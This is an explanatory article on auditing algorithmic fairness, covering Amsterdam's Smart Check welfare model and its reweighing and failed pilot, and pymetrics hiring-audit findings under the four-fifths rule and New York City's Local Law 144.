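The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) offers staff a decision tree for picking a fairness metric. If a system can hurt the people it selects, the tree leads to a choice between the false discovery rate, the false positive rate and the false positive share. The last of these is new here:

false positive share = wrongly flagged people / everyone in the group

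The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate because it saw that metric as more about the model's efficiency than about harm to vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also practical because a city can calculate it without knowing how many errors it missed among people it never investigated.

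But only people with nothing to investigate can be wrongly flagged, and their share differs between groups. If p is a group's base rate, then:

false positive share = (1 − p) × false positive rate

Suppose the model wrongly flags 10% of each group, but the base rate is 60% in the first group and 20% in the second. The false positive rates are then 25% and 12.5%. An honest applicant in the first group is twice as likely to be flagged as one in the second, even though the model satisfies the city's criterion.

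### What the first model got wrong

Lighthouse published four rates for the original model, comparing applicants with and without Dutch nationality. Two more can be calculated from them. The base rate is the share of people whose cases the city judged to deserve investigation, whether for fraud or for honest mistakes.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (selection rate) | 53.04% | 34.58% |
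| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Base rate (derived) | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| True positive rate (derived) | 59.2% | 44.4% |

The model flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants, including 17.68% who were flagged wrongly. Its false positive rate was 43.88%, so 0.1768 / 0.4388 = 40.3% of the group had nothing to investigate, and the other 59.7% (the base rate) merited investigation. The model correctly flagged 53.04% − 17.68% = 35.36% of the group, which is 59.2% of those who merited investigation.

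Dutch applicants were worse off by false discovery rate, because flags against them were more often wrong. The city's measure showed non-Dutch applicants to be worse off, with a figure 1.29 times that for Dutch applicants. The disparity was larger among honest applicants, with non-Dutch applicants flagged at 1.70 times the rate of Dutch applicants.

These rates probably come from data the city had set aside for testing when it trained the model. More than half of the training records were labeled "investigation worthy", which fits base rates of 47% and 60%. Base rates among ordinary applications would be far lower, since caseworkers flagged only around 7% of the beneficiary population. However, the rates could instead come from a later test on recent applications, for which Lighthouse reports a 30% disparity by nationality, close to the 29% given by the rates above. Either way, the table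 is not a reliable guide to the share of real applicants the model would flag.

The sample may also have been small. The smallest group that could produce all four percentages for non-Dutch people is 345. If the group was that size, the margin of error on the false positive share is about 4 percentage points, as large as the gap the city wanted to close. The 18-point gap in false positive rates would still be much too large to be due to chance.

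### Training on past investigations

The model learned from about 3,400 earlier investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned that this could pass on the caseworkers' prejudices. If caseworkers had wrongly recorded more errors for one ethnic group, the model would learn to associate that group with more errors. The city also admitted that its labels depended on subjective judgement.

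Past investigations can also bias a model in a less obvious way. The city found that its caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people, and women more often than men. The first model had the opposite bias on both counts, and was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The caseworkers' bias could have caused the model's. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants in each group, and 70 in each have made a serious error. Caseworkers investigate 100 non-Dutch applicants and find 60 errors. They are quicker to suspect Dutch applicants, so they investigate 128 and also find 60 errors. They have wrongly investigated 40 non-Dutch people and 68 Dutch people. But in their records, 60% of non-Dutch cases and 47% of Dutch cases contain errors, almost exactly the base rates in the table. A model trained on these records would treat traits common among non-Dutch applicants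 as warning signs, although the two groups make errors equally often.

The same reasoning would explain why the model became biased against men. This explanation is only an inference from the published rates, and the groups may really have differed. But it shows why an organisation that trains a model on people it chose to investigate also needs some records of people it picked at random.

### The correction and its side effects

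Before the model went live, the city ran it on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The team knew the project would end unless they could fix this.

The team reweighted the training records by nationality. Cases that deserved investigation counted for less if the person had a non-Western nationality and for more if they had a Western one. The team did the opposite for cases that did not deserve investigation. It did not try to correct any other disparity.

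The correction worked on the chosen measure, giving the two nationality groups almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

Other measures got worse, including the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, which grew substantially. Full-time parents who had done nothing wrong were already more likely to be flagged than people without children, and reweighing substantially widened that gap too. The city missed this because it did not include whether applicants had children in its bias analysis. Reweighing changes the whole model, so correcting for one characteristic can easily affect people who differ in another.

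### The live pilot

Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August 2023, although the city says it started in April. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
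| Reweighed model before the pilot | Almost equal | Men |
| Reweighed model in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also failed at its main task. It sent more people to investigators than the old process did, and the chance that a flagged application deserved investigation barely changed.

The summary on the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method in the final evaluation and produced fewer false positives, but that the evaluation could not establish whether the model discriminated. Lighthouse's account of the performance seems more reliable because it is based on the city's counts, while the platform's summary gives no figures.

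The city's doubts about bias were reasonable. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men (80) and 12.2% of women (98), a ratio of 1.22. The difference of 2.2 percentage points could be chance, because its margin of error is about 3 points. The same ratio would be hard to dismiss as chance if the model had wrongly flagged a quarter of the men. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate.

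### What distribution shift explains

Distribution shift accounts for much of the poor performance. The model had learned from records in which about half of the cases deserved investigation, and then met applicants among whom far fewer did. If only the base rate changes, the odds behind every score shrink by the same factor. Taking 7% as a rough guess at the real base rate, someone at the threshold of 0.56 has odds of:

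(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096

This is a probability of about 9%, so the model was sending people to investigators on fairly weak grounds. A threshold of about 0.94 would have restored the cutoff's original meaning. Lighthouse agrees that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

The reversal is harder to explain. Suppose the reweighed model had a false positive share of 15% in both groups at the base rates in the first table. Its false positive rates would be 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch applicants. If the base rate fell to 7% in both groups and nothing else changed, the false positive shares would be about 35% and 26%. Non-Dutch applicants would again be worse off, which is the opposite of what happened. If the city had already equalised the shares on ordinary applications, there would also be little reason to expect the base rate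 to change.

Something else must have contributed. The applicants of summer 2023 may have differed in other ways from those of 2021, or the correction may have gone too far for them. Investigators may have applied a different standard once their verdicts had consequences. Chance may also have played a part. The pilot model wrongly flagged the same groups as the caseworkers had, so both patterns might have come from the applicants or from the people who judged the flagged cases. The published totals are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

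A test can also hide a shift of this kind. In openresearch.amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*, the analysts mixed old and new cases before splitting them into training and test data, and the average disparity in a model's false positive rates fell from 0.40 to 0.16. They had good reasons to mix the cases, and the model performed equally well with either split. But a city that is about to use a model on next year's applicants learns more by testing it on cases that came after its training data.

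### Does fixing one disparity always worsen another?

Lighthouse Reports compares the problem to whack-a-mole, arguing that reducing one kind of bias always increases another. It argues that when base rates differ, reducing bias in the false positive rate must increase bias in the false discovery rate, in selection rates or in both.

This is stronger than the impossibility theorem, which shows only that several gaps cannot all be zero, not that they cannot all shrink. The next table gives the gaps between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in percentage points, using the base rates of the first model. One column shows the effect of cancelling a random 15% of the flags against non-Dutch applicants. The last column shows a hypothetical, more accurate model that finds 70% of the non-Dutch cases that deserve investigation and 65% of the Dutch ones, with false positive rates of 30% and 22% respectively.

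| Gap in | First model | 15% of non-Dutch flags cancelled | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 | 10.5 | 11.7 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 11.4 | 8.0 |
| True positive rate | 14.8 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| False omission rate | 11.9 | 14.0 | 10.4 |

Cancelling flags narrows the gap in false positive rates without widening the gaps in false discovery rates or selection rates, so the specific claim is wrong. It does widen the gap in the false omission rate, the share of unflagged people whose cases deserved investigation. The more accurate model narrows every gap, so the general claim is also wrong.

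As the whack-a-mole comparison suggests, correcting one disparity can still worsen another if the correction adds no information. Elzayn and Goldin's accounting identity implies that if a globally calibrated score's accuracy stays the same, reducing error imbalance increases miscalibration. Reweighing gave Amsterdam's model no new information, and the gap in false discovery rates grew, whereas better data could have helped both groups.

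### The people the model would score

In late 2021 the city presented Smart Check to its Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who advised on welfare. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. It argued that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and that searching everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

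Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city, argued that reweighing by nationality might leave the model unfair to migrant women, and that fixing that might leave it unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes. In November 2023 he recommended ending the project, because the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. He also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

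Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital-rights group that De Zwart used to run, has since warned about outdated records. If a city's files still show savings that someone has already spent, an algorithm may classify that person as ineligible for benefits. Smart Check used data on assets, so it could have made a similar mistake, and comparing groups would not necessarily reveal it.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

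Bias remained after the model was stopped, because applications went back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept, since many of de Zwart's criticisms also apply to caseworkers. Councillors had already asked how the city kept bias out of its handling of benefit applications, and the city described its efforts in a letter to them (City of Amsterdam, 2020). But it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said her group had always regarded the existing process as discriminatory, but she did not see that as an argument for the model.

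Surveys suggest her distrust is common among people who depend on benefits. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between a human decision after a longer wait and a faster AI decision with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than others to choose AI. Other people overestimated how much recipients trusted it, even when paid for accurate guesses. Offering a right of appeal to a human made little difference. However, the surveys asked about AI that decides on benefits, whereas Smart Check only selected applications for a closer look.

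In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people without technical training to choose criteria for assessing the fairness of a credit-rating model. Participants wanted to compare groups well beyond those the law protects, picked different metrics for different characteristics, and set stricter limits than experts usually do. Some preferred to design their own criteria. The sample is too small to show what the public wants, but it suggests that one metric for all groups would disappoint many people.

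Amsterdam officials chose the false positive share as their fairness metric. The Participation Council influenced the model's inputs, but it objected mainly to the project itself. City councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that the city was informing councillors rather than asking them. She said a checklist can't settle political or ethical questions such as what counts as bias and when profiling is justified.

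### Can an algorithm be fair at all?

IJmker's complaint resembles Narayanan's argument in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people. Narayanan sees fairness as a property of the whole system that makes a decision, including the organisation, its staff and the people it judges.

His first reason is that comparing groups leaves out other kinds of injustice. He asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. A critic might still object to jailing people for crimes they have not committed, or to scores that defendants cannot challenge.

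He also argues that an algorithm's effects depend on the people who use it. In Kentucky, introducing a risk score benefited white defendants more than black ones, which testing the score alone would not have revealed. Within each county, the two groups saw similar increases in release, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in mixed urban counties.

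Finally, Narayanan finds few cases in which treating an algorithmic harm as discrimination led to an adequate remedy. Often the institution itself was failing, or people had no way to appeal. In other cases the dispute was political, such as one over how far a company should make up for past segregation. He thinks democratic debate should settle such disputes, and that the engineers who build a model often lack the authority to do so.

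Smart Check supports part of this. The false positive share could not show whether finding a small number of frauds justified screening every applicant. The city could have met its criterion by wrongly investigating more people in every group. The project also passed its bias test before the pilot but failed in use.

But the city discovered the failure by calculating the same kind of statistics on real decisions. It had also calculated them for its caseworkers and found that the existing process was biased too. These statistics measure how a whole decision-making process treats people, so Narayanan's objection applies mainly to tests of a model in isolation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* avoids the category error by using "algorithmic fairness" to mean fairness when people use algorithms in particular settings.

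Narayanan accepts that unequal error rates are meaningful. He wants organisations to use metrics to diagnose problems, not as targets, so the disagreement is smaller than his title suggests. He and Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who wrote the chapter paired with his, both doubt that anyone can make an algorithm fair. According to Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli's summary in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell considers making algorithms fair a morally important aim but thinks no AI system can be wholly fair.

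### Bias testing under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some of the testing that Amsterdam did voluntarily. The Act classifies as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, and Smart Check would very likely have qualified. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on and the setting in which it will operate. A training set made up only of past investigations might not have met that standard.

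The Act also permits providers of high-risk systems to use especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to this data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Amsterdam could compare nationalities without this permission because EU law does not class nationality as especially sensitive. But nationality does not identify Dutch citizens from migrant families, who may face the same prejudice.

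An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Once the duties apply, a city that builds another system like Smart Check will still have to choose its own fairness metric.

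## Game-based hiring tests: audits that pool jobs and audits that separate them

A company that sells hiring software may have hundreds of models to check, where Amsterdam had one, so its auditors must decide whether to judge them together or one job at a time. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) did both for pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. Black applicants did almost as well as white applicants when the researchers pooled all the jobs, but about one in ten of the individual jobs they could test showed a substantial disparity against black applicants.

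The study covers 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not veto the findings.

### How a game becomes a recommendation

Applicants play 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning. For each client, pymetrics trains a model on two sets of players. The positive examples are at least 50 current employees in the role, chosen by the employer, and the negative examples are random profiles from pymetrics's database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5.

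The score therefore measures how much an applicant plays like the people who already work there. This is different from measuring how good they would be at the job, because the negative examples are people from outside the company rather than poor employees. If an employer's past hiring was skewed, the model may learn the skew. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on job performance, so they could not say how well the scores predict it.

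Pymetrics recommended 58.2% of applicants for the average position. The researchers count everyone else as rejected, because the average position drew 2,404 applications and managers could hardly read them all. This assumption is reasonable, but some clients sorted applicants into finer bands, and the data do not include employers' final hiring decisions.

The vendor, pymetrics, had already tried to remove bias from every model. In a study it funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the training did constrain them to avoid racial and sex disparities. Disparities still appeared when the models were in use. One possible reason is distribution shift, which also affected Amsterdam's model, but this is a guess because Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models.

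### The four-fifths rule and the z-test

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, uses the four-fifths rule as a first check on hiring. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally take this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for that group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the EEOC itself calls this a rule of thumb, and that failing it does not prove discrimination. An employer may still be able to justify the hiring test. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking the part of civil rights law behind such checks.

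A low ratio can also be bad luck, so Bommasani and colleagues add a z-test, which compares the gap between two selection rates with the gap that chance would typically produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the true rates were equal, the absolute value of z would exceed 1.96 about 5% of the time. A position counts as having adverse impact only if the impact ratio is below 0.8 and the absolute value of z is at least 1.96.

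Suppose a model recommends 45 of 100 black applicants and 240 of 400 white applicants. The rates are 45% and 60%, so the impact ratio is 0.75. The combined rate is 57%, which makes z about −2.7, and the position fails both tests. With a fifth as many applicants (9 of 20 and 48 of 80), the rates and the ratio are the same, but z is only −1.2. An employer with the smaller pool may have the same problem but too few applicants to show it statistically.

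### Passing together and failing apart

The pooled rates for pymetrics look reassuring.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Ratio to white rate |
|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 |

Researchers at pymetrics had published similar results. With this many applications, chance cannot explain the difference between black and white applicants (z is around 40), but a ratio of 0.90 easily passes the four-fifths rule.

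US guidelines, however, apply the rule to each job. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a vendor that recommends only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses. Its pooled figures could be perfectly equal. The same thing can happen with less extreme numbers:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst job | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.67 for black applicants |
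| Sales job | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 for white applicants |
| Both jobs | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, with a z-score of 4 in each. The pooled row shows no disparity, even though black applicants for the analyst job face one.

Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact on black applicants at 82 of the 772 positions they could test, or 10.62%. They found it against white applicants at only 4 positions, so opposite disparities can't have cancelled out much in the pooled results. Dilution seems to matter more. At the 82 positions, black applicants would have received 11,513 more recommendations if the models had recommended them as often as the most selected group. That is 29 for every 100 applications they made to those positions, but only about 7 for every 100 they made overall.

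Grouping jobs by broad occupation can still hide adverse impact in individual positions. For computing and mathematical jobs, the average impact ratio for black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but 8 of the 48 positions tested had adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group whose average itself fell below the threshold.

In the study, 25.87% of applications from black people went to positions with adverse impact on black applicants, and 30.70% of black applicants applied to at least one such position. The second figure is higher because a single application to such a position is enough for a person to be counted. If someone applies for four jobs and one has adverse impact, the first figure includes one of their four applications, while the second includes the person. For Asian applicants, the figures are 14.74% of applications and 18.53%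 of people. Many applicants to these positions got a recommendation, so none of these percentages is the share of people whom a biased model rejected.

### Many tests, small samples and missing data

Testing hundreds of positions can produce many false alarms. If none of the 772 had a real disparity, a simple two-group test at the 5% level would still find about 39 significant differences, in one direction or the other. Bommasani and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive findings to 5%.

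The correction uses each test's p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true rates are equal. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, times 0.05. The largest p-value at or below its limit counts as a finding, and so does every smaller one. Suppose five positions have p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.035, 0.045 and 0.20. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so only the first two count as findings, compared with four without the correction.

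| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

After correction, the finding for Hispanic applicants almost disappears, while most of the findings for black and Asian applicants remain. The corrected figures are better for judging how widespread the problem is. But an investigator who is already looking at one employer is running only one test, and Bommasani and colleagues accept that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant in that case.

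The researchers also followed EEOC guidance by leaving out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. This avoids drawing conclusions from a handful of people, but it means they tested only 44% of the positions for black applicants. Even 30 is a small sample. If a position had 30 black and 120 white applicants and the model recommended 60% of the white ones, the z-test would detect a disparity only if the model recommended 40% or fewer of the black ones. It would miss an impact ratio of 0.75, so the other 690 positions are not necessarily fair.

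The largest gap in the data is race, which is missing for about 60% of applicants. Some applicants chose not to answer, and some employers did not let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues did not try to guess anyone's race. They expect their figures to understate the total, because they could not count affected applicants who did not report their race and because many positions fell below the minimum of 30. They are probably right about the number of people affected. It is less clear that the 10.62% is too low, since the employers that refused to collect the data might have had better or worse models than the rest.

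The figures also have limited legal meaning. Applicants came from all over the world, and London was the most common city in the data, so US employment law would not cover many of these jobs. The researchers could not tell whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with a smaller disparity, which is often the next question in an American discrimination case.

### Combinations of race and sex

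An audit can average over people as well as over jobs. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a model that selects every black man and every white woman and nobody else. With equal numbers in each group, the selection rates are:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

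A model can reject every black woman and still show no disparity in an audit by race or an audit by sex. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, though it can happen without intent. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a later experiment in which common correction methods, including reweighting and adjustments to a model's outputs, often satisfied a criterion for single characteristics but violated it badly for combinations of them.

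The pymetrics results also change when the researchers combine race and sex:

| Group | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to them |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 17 (1.75%) | 0.56% |
| Black applicants | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Black women | 56 (8.48%) | 43.84% |
| Black men | 71 (9.67%) | 35.43% |

Across all positions, the models recommended 53.0% of black women and 52.0% of black men, so they don't appear to have treated black women especially badly. Part of the increase must come from a stricter comparison. In the rows for black women and black men, the benchmark is the most selected combination of race and sex, whose rate is normally at least as high as that of the most selected race. Suppose a model recommends 50% of black applicants of either sex, 54% of white men and 66% of white women, with equal numbers of each. It then recommends 60% of white applicants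 overall, so black applicants as a whole have an impact ratio of 50/60, or 0.83, and pass. With the same recommendations, black women and black men each have a ratio of 50/66, or 0.76, and fail.

Comparing more groups makes it easier to fail the four-fifths rule. An auditor should look at the selection rates as well as their ratios before deciding who is at a disadvantage.

### Searching many subgroups

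An auditor can list every combination of race and sex, but adding more characteristics soon makes this impractical. With seven racial categories, two sexes, four age bands and a yes-or-no record of disability, an auditor who can specify or ignore each characteristic has 359 groups to check. At the 5% level, about 18 would show a statistically significant difference by chance.

There also has to be some limit on what counts as a group. Kearns and colleagues note that any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it got wrong, if the auditor is allowed to pick that set afterwards. They therefore consider only groups that a fairly simple rule can define from protected characteristics. They measure a violation of demographic parity as:

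(group's share of the population) × |group's selection rate − overall selection rate|

The calculation for false positive rates is the same but includes only people who do not have the outcome. A model is acceptable if no group's figure exceeds a chosen limit.

Multiplying by group size keeps tiny groups from dominating the results. It also keeps the search statistically manageable, because the data needed grows only in proportion to the number of yes-or-no characteristics, d, even though there are about 2ᵈ combinations of them. Going from 10 characteristics to 20 raises the number of combinations from about a thousand to about a million, but only roughly doubles the sample required.

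The drawback of weighting each gap by the group's share of applicants is that small groups get weak protection. With a limit of 0.02, a group that makes up 10% of applicants can have a selection rate 20 percentage points from the average. A group that makes up 2% has no protection, because even a gap of 100 points would be within the limit. Lowering the limit helps only if there is enough data to measure such small values.

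A computer still has to find the worst group without checking a million of them. Kearns and colleagues proved that this is essentially the same task as training a model to predict the decisions from protected characteristics alone. If race, sex and age together help to predict who gets a recommendation, some group defined by them has an unusual selection rate. In the gerrymandering example, guessing from race alone is right half the time, and so is guessing from sex alone. A rule that uses both is always right, and it also describes the people the model favours. (If the overall selection rate is far from 50%, the auditor has to give the two kinds of wrong guess different weights.)

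No known fast method is guaranteed to find the group in every case. Ordinary learning software often finds it, but a search that finds nothing is only moderate evidence that no such group exists. An auditor can avoid mistaking a chance pattern for a real one by searching half of the records and then testing the suspicious group on the other half, where a chance pattern will usually disappear.

Kearns and colleagues also used the search to train fairer models. Their method resembles the reductions of Agarwal and colleagues, except that the search finds the worst-treated group in each round, so nobody has to list the groups in advance. On a dataset about crime in American communities, with 18 protected characteristics, the method roughly equalized false positive rates across a very large number of groups and still made useful predictions. Multicalibration applies a similar idea to scores.

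### Rejected everywhere

Many employers bought their models from pymetrics, and applicants' game results stayed on file for 330 days. Someone who did badly in January could therefore carry the same results into every application to these employers until late in the year. Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when someone applies to several positions and is recommended for none of them.

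Some people would be rejected everywhere they applied even if employers' decisions were unrelated. For example, if three employers independently reject 50%, 40% and 30% of applicants, 6% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3) of people who apply to all three will be rejected by all three. The researchers calculated their baseline this way, using the actual rejection rates of the positions people applied to.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If every position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, about 3% would have got none. Of the people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. This result has received more attention, but it represents only about 21 of 522 people, and the evidence from smaller numbers of applications is much firmer. For every number of applications the researchers examined, the observed rate was higher than independent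 rejections would produce.

A few cases arose because 42 models served positions at more than one company, so an applicant to two positions that shared a model got the same score twice. Most of the excess involved different models that relied on the same games.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier field experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 applications from fictional people to 108 large American companies and recorded which ones got a reply. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every employer was close to the baseline. This suggests to Bommasani and colleagues that the excess at pymetrics may be specific to hiring through a single vendor.

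The comparison is weaker than it looks because real applicants differ in ability, and a weak candidate will get more rejections than expected by chance, even from unconnected employers. Kline and colleagues designed their fictional applicants to be about equally appealing, which removes most of that effect. The later researchers also had to decide which applications belonged to the same "person", since the experiment rarely sent an identical one twice. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality, so their data show that rejections were correlated, but not how much of the correlation came from sharing a vendor.

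A simulation gives some evidence that these people were not simply unemployable. Pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and each applicant was recommended by at least 52. Real applicants apply for far fewer jobs, so the researchers also ran an analysis limited to models connected to an applicant's real choices through other applicants. In that analysis, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

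Fairness metrics for a single employer cannot detect this harm. Suppose two employers each reject 40% of every racial group. If their decisions are independent, 16% of people who apply to both are rejected by both. If they use the same model, 40% are. Each employer's selection rates and impact ratios are the same in both cases, and equal across groups. Detecting the difference requires records that link each person's applications across employers, and usually only the vendor has them.

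### New York City's audit law

New York City requires some of these calculations by law. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an audit must give selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

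If a tool only produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. An impact ratio based on scoring rates can differ greatly from one based on the employer's actual selections. Suppose 100 black and 100 white applicants take a test, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio for scoring is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are white, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

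The guidance also permits the pooling that hid the disparities at pymetrics. An audit may combine data from several employers, even if they used the tool for different types of job. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some of the data or is using the tool for the first time. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately. Many small employers would then have too little data for a meaningful test, so it is probably best to publish both pooled and separate results, with the number of applicants beside each figure.

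The other requirements are loose too. DCWP sets no standard for statistical significance and does not let auditors infer anyone's race. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Black women submitted about 1.6% of all applications in the pymetrics records, so an auditor who included applicants of unknown race in the total could have left out black women, the group with the highest share of applications going to positions with adverse impact. Local Law 144 does not require employers to act on an audit's findings, although other discrimination laws still apply.

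Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race or combinations of race and sex, which supports the requirement to check combinations. But each audit reports many ratios, some for very small groups, so a single low ratio is weak evidence of a real disparity.

Some audits gave little information about actual hiring. In one, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from HireVue, another vendor. These audits seemed to contain results from the same analyses, so a reader could not tell how any one company treated its own applicants.

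Missing data were common as well. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was unknown for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, and that the tool had selected either none of them or all of them:

selected / (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

Suppose a tool selected 120 of 200 Asian applicants and 65% of the most selected group, and the race of 50 other applicants is unknown. The reported impact ratio is 0.92, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.74, if all 50 were Asian and rejected, to 1.05, if all 50 were Asian and selected. Under this extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belong to one group, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that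 the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

### Compliance and enforcement

Few employers have published an audit. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The other 98% did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a tool meets this definition if its output is the only factor in a decision, is the most important factor, or overrides other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet it, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer that has posted no audit is breaking the law or has concluded that it is exempt. *Null Compliance* (2024) coined the term in its title to describe this situation.

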